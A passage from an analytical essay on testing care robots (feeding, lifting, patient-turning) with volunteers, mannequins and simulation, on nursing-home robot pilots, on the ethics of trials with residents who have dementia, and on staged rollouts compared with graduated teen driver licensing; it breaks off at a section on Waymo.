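This is evidence against the second premise. The software had learned only from people without disabilities, yet it worked for both users. Volunteers had also found the early stops before any disabled person encountered them. But both users already knew the robot from an earlier study, and 24 bites are far too few to show how the system handles rare events such as a violent spasm.

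### Constraints that fit the situation

A fixed rule about touching people will be too strict in some situations and too loose in others. E²-CARE, a system published by Wu and colleagues in June 2026, chooses rules to fit the task, the room and the tool in the robot's hand. For example, a knife near a person is much more dangerous when the blade points towards them than when it points away. The system therefore adds a rule about the blade's direction when somebody is near, and removes the rule when they leave or the robot puts the knife down.

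Engineers write the hard constraints in advance, such as keeping the robot at least 10 centimetres from people while it is cutting, and the robot must never violate them. A language model proposes soft constraints, such as not blocking the user's view of the television. A safety filter then picks the movement closest to the one the robot proposed, subject to both kinds of constraint. It may violate a soft constraint by an amount *s*, with a penalty of *s*². Doubling the violation quadruples the penalty, which favours several small violations over one large one.

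The researchers first checked whether the system chose the right rules, using an accurate map of each simulated room and human judgements of which rules were needed. Across feeding, cooking, grooming and bathing, it found 89 to 95 percent of the necessary rules, and 86 to 91 percent of the rules it proposed were valid. The rules it missed make the robot's limits too loose, and the invalid ones can make them overly conservative.

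They then ran the whole system in 130 simulated homes, 30 of which contained equipment such as hospital beds and patient hoists. The table covers six of their eight scenarios and gives the percentage of time the robot satisfied every constraint in each.

| Task | No constraints | Fixed constraints | Fitted constraints | Fitted constraints, perfect perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding someone who is watching television | 35 | 42 | 96 | 100 |
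| Feeding someone who is eating in company | 36 | 42 | 90 | 95 |
| Cooking near the person | 46 | 69 | 92 | 100 |
| Combing hair in front of the television | 38 | 60 | 87 | 97 |
| Bathing someone on a bath chair | 34 | 55 | 75 | 83 |
| Bathing someone in bed | 42 | 44 | 66 | 74 |

The comparison flatters the fitted constraints somewhat, because the score includes matters of comfort that a fixed set of safety rules was never meant to cover. Bathing had the worst results. When the robot washed someone in bed, it broke at least one constraint about a third of the time, and about a quarter of the time even with perfect perception, so better cameras alone wouldn't solve the problem. (The paper's text gives a range of 82.8 to 96.1 percent for the system, which leaves out both bathing scenarios.)

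A competing method often fitted so many constraints that no movement could satisfy them all, and the robot stopped at a barrier that didn't correspond to any danger. This is the freezing robot problem with a different cause.

Wu and colleagues also tested their system on real robot arms that fed people in the company of others or prepared food beside them. Five people aged 20 to 26 took part in each scenario. They rated the robot's safety, the appropriateness of its behaviour and their satisfaction on a seven-point scale. For feeding, all three ratings were significantly higher with the fitted constraints than without any constraints, and appropriateness improved most.

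The cooking ratings were high, but there was nothing to compare them with, because the researchers left out the unconstrained condition. The robot was holding sharp tools, and this blanket exclusion was clearly right, since no result could have justified letting an unconstrained robot point a knife at a volunteer. The choice of participants is a greater weakness. A healthy 23-year-old can lean away from a spoon or get up from the table, so their feeling of safety is weak evidence of how safe a frail resident would feel. The researchers did not test bathing with people, although it had the worst results in simulation.

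### Feeding robots outside the laboratory

Some feeding robots have been tested with the people they are meant to help. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) describes a large two-armed robot that first delivered about 2,000 bites to nine able-bodied people. It then spent three days at the home of Henry Evans, who could not speak or move his limbs after a stroke, and delivered 70 bites without an anomaly. Almost all of its practice with people was therefore with able-bodied stand-ins. Even if those 70 bites were the only ones it attempted with Evans, the true anomaly rate could still be as high as about 4 percent.

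*Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, by Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, describes two tests of a feeding robot outside the lab. In the first, six people with motor impairments each used the robot to eat a meal in a cafeteria, an office or a conference room. In the second, one person, Jonathan Ko, ate ten meals with it at home over five days. According to the University of Washington's *Assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025), the robot picked up about 80 percent of entrees in the first study, which matched the threshold for success that users had named in another study. Ko sometimes ate in bed or in dim light in front of the television, where the robot's default settings did not work well, but he could adjust them and ate every meal. He is a co-author of the paper, however, and a new owner might have had more trouble.

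A feeding robot that drops a piece of chicken on the plate has failed but hurt nobody. Success rates for picking up food therefore measure usefulness, but they help very little in judging safety at the mouth, where failures should be much rarer and matter much more. Even a hundred meals are too few to establish how often a robot will press a fork into somebody's gum.

In *FEAST*, Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025) describe a feeding robot they built after consulting 19 people who need help with eating. Users can change how the robot communicates and how they control it, for example by inventing their own gestures. The researchers tested it in the homes of two care recipients, for three meals each, and with an occupational therapist who had never seen the system. They report that every user managed to adapt it to their needs. *FEAST* and the Washington study both suggest that homes vary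 too much for developers to foresee every arrangement in a laboratory, but that users can handle much of the variation themselves if the robot lets them.

Adoption of feeding robots remains low. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) still calls it an open challenge to build a robot that suits social meals and adapts to a wide range of users. Keely, Franco and colleagues (2025), in *Kiri-Spoon*, list nine feeding devices developed since the 1970s, only two of which, Obi and Neater Eater, were still on sale. They attribute the low adoption more to dropped and spilled food than to excessive caution.

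Keely and colleagues' own remedy is a soft plastic spoon that curls around the food. Four disabled people at a residential centre tried it on an Obi robot. They found it about as comfortable as an ordinary spoon, and more of the food reached their mouths, but it did badly with large, flat pieces such as bread and lettuce. A robot with this kind of spoon doesn't have to scoop and twist as precisely, so it needs less practice.

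### Learning to lift without a patient

Lifting a person is riskier than feeding one because the robot bears the person's weight and can't safely let go. Miller and colleagues trained the humanoid robot AIREC entirely in simulation. A single graphics card ran 2,048 simulated bedrooms at once, and the policy became competent in about an hour. The simulated people weighed 11 to 33 kilograms and were 115 to 180 centimetres tall. The real mannequin was 155 centimetres tall but weighed only 15 kilograms, about as much as a three-year-old. AIREC's shoulder motors are too weak to lift most adults.

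The simulated wheelchair was fixed to the floor, so some policies made the robot push hard against it while lowering the person, which would have tipped over a real chair. The researchers corrected this by making the simulated chair slightly larger, so that the robot learned to keep clear of it. They also had to slow the movements to a third of their original speed because the real motors responded differently from the simulated ones.

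They could not prevent AIREC from halting frequently as it lowered the mannequin into the chair. The robot halts when a joint strays too far from its commanded position or needs too much torque. These stops protect the robot, but an abrupt halt could frighten a person held above a wheelchair in its arms, and could be dangerous if she then tried to free herself.

Simulation is most valuable for events that would be unethical to stage with a patient. To imitate spasms, Miller and colleagues pushed the simulated person's chest with a force of 300 to 500 newtons at random, in one time step out of ten on average. If each push lasts a thirtieth of a second, a 400-newton push changes the speed of a 22-kilogram body by about 0.6 metres per second. In response, the policy learned to hold the person more tightly, with one hand over the person's shoulder and the body closer to the robot's chest.

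This is impressive, but a push reproduces only part of what a spasm does. A push moves the whole body from outside, whereas a spasm can suddenly straighten a knee or bend an arm, changing the shape of what the robot is holding. The tighter hold might also hurt. The researchers chose the holding points partly for comfort, but the reward took no account of how hard the robot pressed, so it did not discourage squeezing the person's ribs. The real robot only replayed a recorded movement, so it could not have reacted if the mannequin had jerked. Miller and colleagues had also wrapped the mannequin's wrists and knees loosely together to simplify the test.

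Remote control worked poorly for this task. An expert tried to lift the mannequin by moving a small puppet that AIREC copied, but the mannequin kept slipping faster than the operator could respond. A robot maker that collects examples of lifting this way may therefore get mostly attempts that end in a drop.

Robots have lifted living people before. RIBA, a Japanese robot with touch sensors in its arms, could carry a patient weighing up to 61 kilograms, according to Asia Research News. Miller and colleagues explain that robots of that generation followed a planned path while a caregiver made adjustments for each person and did some of the work, such as lifting the legs. RIBA shows that a maker can let a robot touch patients without leaving it alone with them.

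### From mannequins to people

In *It Worked on a Mannequin, But Not on a Human*, Matsumura, Miyake and colleagues report the most direct test of a substitute. They programmed Dry-AIREC, a humanoid from the same research programme, to roll a person from their back onto their side, as nurses do to prevent pressure sores. The robot turned the knee 30 degrees before lifting the shoulder, because they had calculated that this order requires less force at the shoulder. The roll worked on all six mannequins they tried, which differed in size and weight.

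The researchers then tested the robot on seven volunteers, aged from their twenties to their sixties. They planned three versions, with the knee turned first by 30 degrees, by 15 degrees or not at all, but abandoned the version with no initial turn because some people reported pain. This doesn't contradict the mannequin tests, which used only the 30-degree version. If anything, it supports the calculation, which had predicted that pushing the knee and shoulder together would take more force.

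But the volunteers also complained about problems that neither the mannequins nor the calculation had revealed. The robot's fingers hurt them by catching on the shoulder while sliding underneath, and the hand pressed the shoulder down while turning it. Matsumura and colleagues propose a more slippery hand that enters from the side. Seven consenting adults who could report pain were enough to find these faults without any patient being hurt. However, healthcare professionals who took part warned that people who need frequent turning often have stiff joints and fragile skin.

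Peiros, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Twins*, built a motorised shoulder for robots to practise on. It moves at least as far as a human shoulder in every direction they compared, and software can limit it to a particular patient's smaller range. When a robot moves the arm past that limit, the motors push back with a torque equal to a chosen stiffness multiplied by the overshoot angle. The team used it to rehearse raising an arm to put on a sleeve and reaching under the armpit, as in a patient transfer.

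The device could represent people with conditions such as muscular dystrophy, whose joints move very differently from those of the average volunteer. It also records exactly how far the robot went past the limit, which researchers can't measure in the same way in a living person. But its resistance is weak. In the accuracy tests, the highest stiffness was 1.5 newton metres per radian, so an overshoot of 10 degrees produced a torque of only 0.26 newton metres. The team estimates that their robot arm needs about 0.7 newton metres to detect resistance reliably. At that stiffness, the arm would detect it only 27 degrees past the limit, when a real stiff shoulder might already be injured. Peiros and colleagues add that the device is bulky and that some parts bend under high forces.

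In *Simulating Safe Bite Transfer in Robot-Assisted Feeding*, San, Ravichandram and colleagues (2025) simulated a soft head with a movable jaw. They varied how deep the spoon went and the angles at which it entered and left. The best choice was to move the spoon straight in to a depth of 7 centimetres, slightly more than the length of its bowl, and straight out. This produced a peak entry force of 2.89 newtons, averaged over the points of contact. The greatest depth they simulated was 10 centimetres, which should not be tested on a person.

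This result assumes that the head stays still, and the model has no moving tongue or lips. San and colleagues had yet to check its forces against real measurements. Still, the result suggests that a normal bite involves forces far below the 65 newtons at which Chang and colleagues' utensil breaks. The breakaway is a last resort, and a robot could hurt someone's mouth many times without triggering it.

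### What no stand-in has taught yet

Taken literally, the second premise is false for these robots. Volunteers taught one feeding robot when to offer food, researchers calculated the less painful way to roll someone over, and a simulator produced a firmer grip against sudden pushes. A weaker version of the premise still holds, because volunteers, calculations and simulators are worst at representing how frail people differ from others.

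Sudden movement is the easiest to reproduce, because volunteers turn their heads and start talking without being told to. Spasms are harder, but researchers could do much more than push the chest at random. The motors in an artificial shoulder could jerk the arm as well as resist movement, and a simulated patient could stiffen its own body. Building these would be difficult, but it wouldn't put patients at risk.

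A larger gap is that none of these mannequins or simulators measures the damage dragging does to fragile skin, which can tear when a hand drags across it, even if the force is well below any collision limit. A mannequin with sensors under its surface could show where a robot's hand drags. Researchers would still need to learn how much dragging an 85-year-old's skin can bear, and it would be wrong to injure people to find out.

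Stand-ins for residents in robot tests don't feel the fear a resident might. A volunteer knows what the robot is, has agreed to the experiment and trusts the researchers to stop it. A resident with dementia may wake to find a robot's arm under her back, and she may scream, go rigid or grab its wrist. An actor could imitate some of these reactions, but the maker would first have to learn from residents what they are. Nurses already see how people react when someone lifts them unexpectedly, so with consent the maker could record those reactions before its robot touches anyone, rather than learn them from the robot's mistakes.

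## What eldercare pilots have shown

Tests on mannequins and healthy volunteers can't show how a confused resident reacts to a robot's arm. Nursing homes have used robots for years, but their experience provides little evidence either, because few of their robots touch residents, and the lifting machines among them assist a carer rather than work alone.

### Most care robots watch or talk

Care robots fall into four groups by what they may do: talk to people, watch them, carry things, or physically handle people. The best count comes from *Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026), which analysed a 2017 survey of 857 Japanese nursing homes, 26 percent of which had at least one robot.

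| What the robot does | Group | Share of homes |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts staff when a resident leaves bed or falls | Watch | 14.9% |
| Comforts or talks to residents | Talk | 2.8% |
| Supports a carer who wears it while lifting | Handle, through the carer | 4.7% |
| Helps a carer move a resident, without being worn | Handle | 3.3% |
| Helps with bathing | Handle | 2.9% |
| Helps residents get about indoors | Handle | 0.8% |
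| Helps residents get about outdoors | Handle | 0.5% |
| Helps with using the toilet | Handle | 0.5% |

Some homes had several types of device. Excluding devices that carers wear, at most 8.6 percent of homes had a machine that physically helped residents, and 17.4 percent had one that monitored or talked to them. The government has no category for machines that carry things, so a laundry robot would count as "other".

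These figures are based on a broad definition of a robot. *Issues in applications of nursing care robots* explains that Japan's health ministry defines a robot as any machine that senses, makes judgements and acts. In later surveys by some of the same researchers, the category of monitoring robots included bed sensors. Much of what these studies call robot adoption may therefore be equipment that can't collide with people.

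Research on robots for older people has a similar emphasis. *Exploring fear in human-robot interaction* sorted 49 studies by the robot's main purpose. Sixteen covered robots for companionship, eight covered robots for communication and surveillance, and five covered therapeutic robots such as the toy seal Paro. Only seven covered robots that assist with everyday activities, which included medication schedules as well as physical help. The other 13 covered robots with several functions. However, the review was about social robots, so it was bound to find many of them.

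### Why so few robots handle residents

A lack of demand doesn't explain the shortage. In South Korea, researchers at Kyung Hee University surveyed 115 nursing home workers in August and September 2026. The workers rated moving residents as their heaviest burden, at 72.3 out of 100, and it was also the task they most wanted robots to help with, according to The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026).

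Safety rules are an unlikely explanation too, at least in Japan. In 2013 the government chose its first priorities for care robots, which included machines to lift people and help them walk and use the toilet. It added bathing a year later. Officials were paying companies to develop robots that handle people, so a general ban on such robots seems unlikely.

Cost probably matters more. In 2017, regional subsidies typically covered half the price of a robot, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000). If a robot cost more than 200,000 yen, the home paid everything above the 100,000 yen subsidy, so the scheme favoured cheap devices. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka, 2021) notes that the cap rose to 300,000 yen in 2018, and that a separate fund had offered up to 3 million yen per home in 2016. In the United States, *Perceptions of Humanoid Robots in Caregiving* (Imtiaz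 and Khan, 2024) surveyed 269 nursing home administrators about obstacles to using humanoid robots. Cost was a major concern, along with malfunctions, privacy rules and the risk of residents tripping over a robot, but these were expectations rather than reports of what had happened.

Technical limits also matter. *Attitudes of Arab Family Caregivers in Israel Toward Robot-Delivered Care* lists ROBEAR, a robot meant to lift people from bed to wheelchair, as still in development. The humanoid AIREC is too weak to lift most adults. In a Japanese government pilot in 40 nursing homes, described in the 2021 paper, carers said that non-wearable movement aids took time to use, although they also reported better communication and greater safety.

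Nobody has measured how much each of these obstacles contributes, and they overlap. For example, a maker may have a safety rule that keeps its robot away from patients because the motors are too weak. Dropping the rule would cause accidents long before it led to a useful lifting robot.

### What Japanese nursing homes reported

The most useful evidence about residents comes from Yong Suk Lee, Toshiaki Iizuka and Karen Eggleston, who published *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* in January 2025. According to their brief for the Cato Institute, they surveyed Japanese nursing homes in early 2020 and again in 2022. Both times they asked about robots, other technology, staffing, management and quality of care, and in 2022 they also asked how much homes used robots for particular tasks. According to I Advance Senior Care's *New Study Reveals Using Robots in Nursing Homes Correlates with Higher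 Employee Retention*, 265 homes answered both surveys.

Homes with more robots had slightly more staff, and their staff left less often. The average home had 7.7 monitoring robots in 2020, and doubling that number was associated with a 3 percent increase in carers and nurses, or about 1.2 people. As homes adopted robots, especially monitoring robots, they used restraints less and had fewer bed sores. *Robot adoption in nursing homes is positively correlated with productivity* (2024), a summary by the think tank ITIF, reports a 26 percent drop in bed sores and a 7 percent drop in night-time falls.

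The finding on restraints is striking because a restraint is a blanket safety measure that prevents falls by stopping a resident from getting up at all. If a sensor alerts the night nurse when a resident is getting out of bed, the nurse has less reason to tie her down. A robot that never touches anyone may therefore have helped staff replace an overly conservative constraint with case-by-case judgement.

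The surveys can't establish that the robots caused these improvements, although ITIF writes as if they did. Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston controlled for the homes' size, management and location, but their 2026 paper describes the earlier results as correlational. A home that hires a better manager might buy sensors and stop using restraints in the same year without either change causing the other.

For staffing, the 2026 paper does try to isolate the effect of robots. Homes that bought robots in 2017 already differed from the rest. For instance, they were larger, and 68 percent had a human resources manager, compared with 58 percent of the others. The researchers therefore used the number of robots each Japanese prefecture (region) planned to subsidise as an instrumental variable, meaning an outside influence that affects how likely a home is to buy a robot but that the home doesn't control.

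The method divides the plan's effect on staffing trouble by its effect on robot adoption. Suppose a more generous plan raises the share of homes with robots by 10 percentage points and lowers the share that report trouble keeping staff by 2.6 points. If the plan affects staff retention only through robots, the extra 10 percent of homes must account for the whole improvement. Adopting robots then lowers a home's chance of reporting trouble by 2.6/10, or 26 percentage points.

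The paper's estimate is 26 points, with a margin of error that runs from about 2 points to 50. A plain comparison of homes with and without robots showed a difference of less than 2 points. Using the same method as for the 26-point estimate, the paper also estimates that robots led homes to employ 28 percent more carers and 39 percent more nurses. All the extra staff had flexible, often part-time contracts, and the survey didn't record hours, so the homes may not have provided any more hours of care.

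The weak point is the assumption that subsidy plans affect staffing only through robots. A prefecture that plans to subsidise many robots may also be helping its nursing homes in other ways. The researchers controlled for other subsidies and found that prefectures with and without robot subsidies had similar labour markets. These checks make the assumption more plausible but can't prove it. The researchers did not use this method for restraints, bed sores or falls, so the causal evidence doesn't cover residents' safety.

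Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston also found that homes with mobility robots, which help residents with daily physical activities, had more falls. They suggest that vulnerable residents can get into difficulty when they try to move around more with new technology. This is the clearest sign of harm in any of these studies, but the number of falls alone can be misleading. Suppose a resident walks for 10 minutes a day and falls twice a year. With a robot's help, she walks for 40 minutes a day and falls three times a year. She has one more fall a year, but falls less than half as often per hour of walking. To judge the robot, the home would need to know how long she walked, what the robot was doing when she fell, and how badly she was hurt.

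### Why carers rejected a lifting robot

The anthropologist James Wright spent seven months in a Japanese care home that he calls Sakura, watching how staff worked before, during and after the arrival of three robots: Hug, which lifts people, the toy seal Paro and the humanoid Pepper. He told Danely in *Relatives and Robots* that the carers rejected Hug, perhaps more firmly than the other two. More than 80 percent of the carers reported back pain, and the Japanese government and companies that paid for the development of lifting robots had expected carers to welcome them.

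The carers wanted to care for residents with their own hands. They found it disrespectful to move someone by machine, "like a piece of luggage", as one put it. They said they needed to be physically close to residents, and the robots put more distance between them. The robots also added work, because someone had to clean, store, update and move them.

These carers accepted other technology. They kept records on tablets, and the home later bought robot vacuum cleaners, which did a job nobody wanted. Wright blames the way the care robots were developed. He had also spent three months with the engineers who ran Japan's largest care robot project, and he found that they had very little connection with the people who were supposed to use the results.

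Managers are more positive. When Eggleston and colleagues surveyed more than 700 managers in January 2020, 87.6 percent agreed that non-wearable lifting robots reduce the physical burden on staff. Both accounts can be true, since a robot can reduce the strain on carers and still go unused because they dislike how it changes their work. Managers don't do most of the lifting, so their answers are weak evidence that carers use the robots. But Wright studied only one home, and carers elsewhere may feel differently.

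Sakura matters for the argument about later risk because the home gained little experience of robot lifting even though no safety rule kept Hug away from residents. It had permission to use Hug and plenty of people who needed lifting, but the staff preferred not to use it. Loosening a safety constraint won't make carers willing to use a robot, so a maker that wants such experience has to build one they are willing to use.

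### A robot in a couple's home

A pilot in New Hampshire shows how much a robot can do without physically handling anyone. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes Brian and Brenda Marquis, both 59. Brian has dementia and a brain injury from a car crash in 2012. Brenda, who uses a motorised wheelchair, looks after him, and they couldn't find enough home carers. After their second service dog died, she wrote to a robotics professor at the University of New Hampshire to ask about robotic dogs.

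The university's laboratory gave them a wheeled robot called Stretch 4, which the couple named Robbie. Several times a day it rolls into the living room and asks Brian whether he wants to exercise. If he says yes, its screen plays a workout video. It also reminds him to take his medication, eat lunch and drink water.

All of these tasks belong to the "talk" group, and they are useful to a household that is short of help. A robot that isn't allowed to touch people can therefore still be useful, but the rule limits which work it can take over. For example, it can remind people to eat but can't feed someone who is unable to lift a fork.

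A robot's speech can also lead to physical harm. Brian, who has a brain injury, stands up to exercise when the robot suggests it and could lose his balance. A mistimed reminder could lead him to take his tablets twice. A safety filter that only monitors the distance between robot and person would miss both dangers. Brenda lives with him and can step in, but a person with dementia who lived alone would not have that protection.

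Stretch's plain shape has a safety advantage, since a humanoid could trip and injure someone with limited mobility. Its maker, Hello Robot, presents this simplicity as a strength. When the university's researchers asked older adults in memory care units what they wanted, many preferred a robot that looked like a pet, and some compared Stretch to a coat hanger. The professor, Momotaz Begum, says her team learned over time that the look doesn't matter. Their experience differed from what people had said in advance, which is one modest reason not to design a care robot from surveys alone.

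### What recent pilots recorded

A pilot can make the next robot safer only if somebody records what went wrong. Haba, Miyashita and colleagues (2026) did this better than many in *Nonverbal AI-Based Communication Robot for Staff in Disaster-Affected Care Facilities*. In 2025 they placed LOVOT, a 4.2-kilogram companion robot that moves on its own, in three care units in a part of Japan hit by an earthquake and floods. Each unit had the robot for two weeks, went without it for two, and then repeated the cycle. The researchers asked staff about collisions, falls or accidents the robot had caused, and whether they felt unsafe.

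Staff reported no adverse events, and their well-being did not measurably improve. Twelve robot-weeks without an incident is encouraging but doesn't establish much, because the true rate could still be as high as one incident every four robot-weeks. One of the units cared for people with dementia, but all 49 participants were employees. A nurse can easily step around a small robot, so the staff's answers don't show how safe it is for a resident with a walking frame.

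Acceptance scores are poor evidence of safety. In the second period, staff in the dementia unit gave the robot somewhat different scores for how much they liked it and how calm it made them feel, though the differences weren't statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. LOVOT adapts its behaviour to the preferences of the people around it, so it may become more likeable with practice without getting better at avoiding their feet. The same caution applies to a Norwegian pilot described in *Innovations in geriatric care*, in which residents and staff enjoyed the humanoid robot Pepper but had practical and ethical concerns.

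Some studies are designed in a way that rules out learning how safely a robot moves around people. *Evaluating a Social Robot Reception Service in an Italian Geriatric Hospital* describes a plan for two humanoid robots, Pepper and Nao, to receive people at a hospital for older patients. The robots stay plugged in and in one place, and can only gesture and move their heads. Participants must not lean on them, a researcher stays nearby, and the session ends if anyone is too frightened to continue. These precautions make sense for testing a reception desk, but even a perfect safety record there would not show how safely the same robots would move through a corridor full of patients.

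In China, *Conditions and Pathways for Integrating Smart Care Robots Into Long-Term Care Facilities* reports interviews with nursing assistants at five facilities in Sichuan. Most lacked direct or long-term experience with care robots, so their worries about accidents and blame were predictions. South Korea's government plans to start with pilots of smart homes and care facilities and gradually move to supplying robots.

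Larger reviews suggest that poor records are common. *Embodied robots in rehabilitation-oriented interventions for older adults with disability* covers robots that train people's hands, arms, balance and walking, often through physical contact. It found that studies reported too little about safety, adverse events and withdrawals, and it warns that adverse events may have occurred even where a study doesn't mention them. A robot maker reading such a study might learn that patients' grip improved but not how often the robot pulled too hard.

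*Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* (Kim and Jeon, 2026) reviewed 34 randomised trials with 2,476 participants, including children as well as older people. Of the seven outcomes it pooled, which included depression, agitation and quality of life, only neuropsychiatric symptoms improved significantly. That result disappeared in five of six checks that each left out one study. Kim and Jeon conclude that the evidence doesn't yet support routine use. Their review covered only social robots, so the conclusion applies to companionship and therapy and leaves open whether a robot can safely lift a resident.

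One Tokyo care centre reported that its rate of physical accidents fell by 30 percent after it introduced five types of robots. Eggleston and colleagues, who noted this result in 2021, call such reports anecdotal. Without a comparison with similar centres, nobody can tell whether the robots caused the drop or which of the five types helped.

### Whether dependent people should take part

Some robot trials have included people with dementia. *Intelligent Robot Interventions for People With Dementia* pooled randomised trials of humanoid and animal robots in this group, though the trials were small and mostly involved women. According to Kim and Jeon, an Australian group of 415 people with dementia took part in research on Paro. Paro is soft and stays where somebody puts it. Far fewer people with dementia have taken part in tests of strong robots that work by themselves, such as the humanoid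 that rolled seven consenting volunteers onto their sides.

There is a serious ethical case for continuing to test care robots on volunteers rather than on residents with advanced dementia. A volunteer can weigh the risk, say where it hurts and go home. A resident with advanced dementia may be unable to do any of these, and she depends on the people who want her to take part for everything else. If a robot bruises her while its maker learns how to hold people, most of the benefit goes to later residents. Her daughter's signature makes the test lawful in many places, but the resident still bears the risk.

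Many people who can speak for themselves also dislike the idea. In a second survey by the Kyung Hee researchers, 31.7 percent of 104 older South Koreans were concerned about robots touching their bodies, and 29.8 percent worried that fewer people would visit them.

Leaving frail people out of trials doesn't keep them away from robots. In 2017, Japanese care homes that owned robots had a slightly larger share of residents in the two highest categories of need than homes without robots, 64 percent compared with 62. These residents most need lifting, bathing and watching, so they will be the main users of whatever companies sell. If trials include only healthy adults, the first frail people whom robots handle will be customers, and nobody may be counting the injuries. Excluding frail people from the benefits can also be unfair. Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Aspects of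 the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care*, reviewed 248 publications and found that social robots might make people less dependent on others, but might also lower the quality of care if homes give the robots tasks they can't do well. Only evidence from the people receiving care can show which happens.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a robot can be tested on residents without learning on them. The maker can fix the robot's policy before the trial, so that it never tries out new movements on a resident. Researchers still record every grip, halt and complaint, then improve the policy elsewhere and test the new version on volunteers before using it with residents. This meets most of the objection to trial and error on dependent people and still gives the maker the evidence it lacks. Even a fixed policy can hurt someone, so the trial should involve only residents who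 need lifting anyway, with a carer ready to take over.

Consent also has to continue after the form is signed. The robot in New Hampshire asks Brian Marquis for a yes or no before each exercise session, and a carer using a lifting robot could do something similar before each lift. A resident who can't answer in words can still refuse by stiffening, pulling away or crying out. The carer should stop when she does, even if her daughter has agreed and the robot's sensors register nothing unusual. Researchers should count that refusal as a result, because a robot that residents repeatedly push away isn't ready to lift them, even if its grip is gentle.

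## Widening a system's permissions in stages

A staged rollout expands a system's users, settings or permissions step by step, and each step depends on results from the last. The rollout plan sets out in advance how to decide, for example, whether a robot that has safely lifted a few consenting residents with a carer beside it may lift more people, or lift them with less help.

A rollout plan needs four parts. For the care home, they could be:

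1. A limit. At first, the robot lifts only residents who can tell it to stop, and only during the day.
2. A supervisor. A carer stands within reach of the resident and the stop button.
3. Evidence that opens the next stage. The robot has to complete 1,000 lifts without an injury.
4. A result that sends the robot back. After any injury, or two near-drops in a month, it returns to mannequins until the maker has found and fixed the cause.

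Even if all 1,000 lifts go well, the true injury rate could be as high as 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a resident lifted four times a day could expect an injury about every 83 days. On that evidence, the home might reasonably let the robot lift more residents, but it should keep the carer present.

A delay prevents harm while it lasts but produces no evidence of how the system behaves in use. If the home leaves the robot in its crate for a year, the robot hurts nobody that year, and the home learns nothing about how it handles people. Even if the maker used the time to build stronger motors, nobody in the home would have seen them lift anyone.

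The third premise of the argument about later risk is that somebody will eventually lift the exclusion, or that it will fail. In a staged rollout, people plan from the start to lift the limits, so the rollout's history shows how quickly they did so and what they had learned by then.

### Graduated licences for young drivers

The best data on the outcomes of widening permissions in stages come from teenage drivers. Every US state adopted some form of graduated licensing between 1996 and 2011, according to NIH's *Graduated drivers licensing programs reduce fatal teen crashes* (2011). New drivers first drive only under supervision. They may then drive unsupervised, but with a ban on driving at night, carrying several young passengers, or both. Drivers under 18 can get a full licence only after these two stages.

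In *Graduated driver licensing and fatal crashes involving 16- to 19-year-old drivers*, Masten, Foss and Marshall (2011) analysed fatal crashes in all 50 states and the District of Columbia for every quarter from 1986 to 2007. Graduated licensing was associated with 26 percent fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-old drivers but 12 percent more among 18-year-olds, who no longer face the restrictions. Earlier studies had also found a fall among 16-year-olds, according to *Licensing programs reduce deaths among youngest drivers*, from the UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health.

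Other studies also found fewer fatal crashes among younger drivers. *Graduated licensing laws and fatal crashes of teenage drivers* compared states by the strength of their laws, using the crash rates of drivers aged 30 to 59 to account for other changes on the roads. States with good laws had 30 percent fewer fatal crashes among 15- to 17-year-olds than states with poor ones, and states with fair laws had 11 percent fewer. The three studies that NIH describes found reductions of 8 to 14 percent at ages 16 and 17.

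The rise at 18 could cancel much of this gain. Ignoring ages 17 and 19, it would cancel all of it if 18-year-olds would otherwise have had about 2.2 times as many fatal crashes as 16-year-olds (26 divided by 12).

One possible explanation is that a teenager who has never driven at night or with a car full of friends does both for the first time at 18, with nobody watching. Another is that some teenagers skip the stages by waiting until they turn 18 to get a licence, since most states apply the rules only to new drivers under 18. *Driver licensing and reasons for delaying licensure among young adults ages 18-20* attributes this second explanation to Masten and colleagues, and notes that there was little reliable data on when young people get their licences.

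The crash figures can't separate the two explanations. Masten and colleagues counted fatal crashes per person of each age, licensed or not. If more people start driving at 18, that rate goes up even if nobody has become a worse driver.

Later evidence somewhat supports the second explanation. Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2022), in *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers*, studied 136,643 people aged 16 to 24. Applicants aged 16 and 17, who had to follow graduated rules and take driver education, did better in the licence examination than applicants aged 18 to 24, who were exempt from both. So people who start late and skip the stages seem to be less prepared. But the two groups may also differ in wealth or in whether their parents own a car they can practise in, and passing the examination is much easier than driving on a wet road at midnight.

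The explanations call for different remedies. If the stages withhold practice that drivers need, states should add that practice, such as night driving with a parent in the passenger seat. If teenagers are waiting the stages out, states should apply them to new drivers of every age. A limit on robots that expired on a fixed date would create the same loophole, because a care home could leave its robot in the crate until that date and then start with an unrestricted machine that its staff had never used.

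Delay alone also reduces crashes. *Graduated licensing laws and fatal crashes of teenage drivers* found that fatal crash rates among 15- to 17-year-olds were lower the longer states made them wait for a permit or licence. This is expected, because teenagers who aren't yet allowed to drive seldom crash. The study measured crashes at the ages when the delay applied, so it doesn't show how well those teenagers drove afterwards.

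Teenagers are an imperfect model for machines. They mature between 16 and 18 whether or not they drive, whereas a robot's software doesn't improve while the robot sits unused. Teenagers also learn individually, but a software update can spread the lesson from one robot's mistake, or a flaw, to the whole fleet. The licensing data cover 22 years and 50 states, which allows comparisons that no single company's rollout can match. Graduated licensing is good evidence that limited practice is safer than full freedom while the limits last, but much weaker evidence about what happens to a machine once they end.

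### Waymo and the freeway

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, is the longest-running example with machines. It started testing cars without a driver in Phoenix in 2017. In October 2018 it got California's first permit for driverless testing, according to Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018). The permit covered city streets, rural roads and highways with speed limits of 65 miles per hour, but Waymo didn't offer freeway rides to the public until seven years later, in November 2025.

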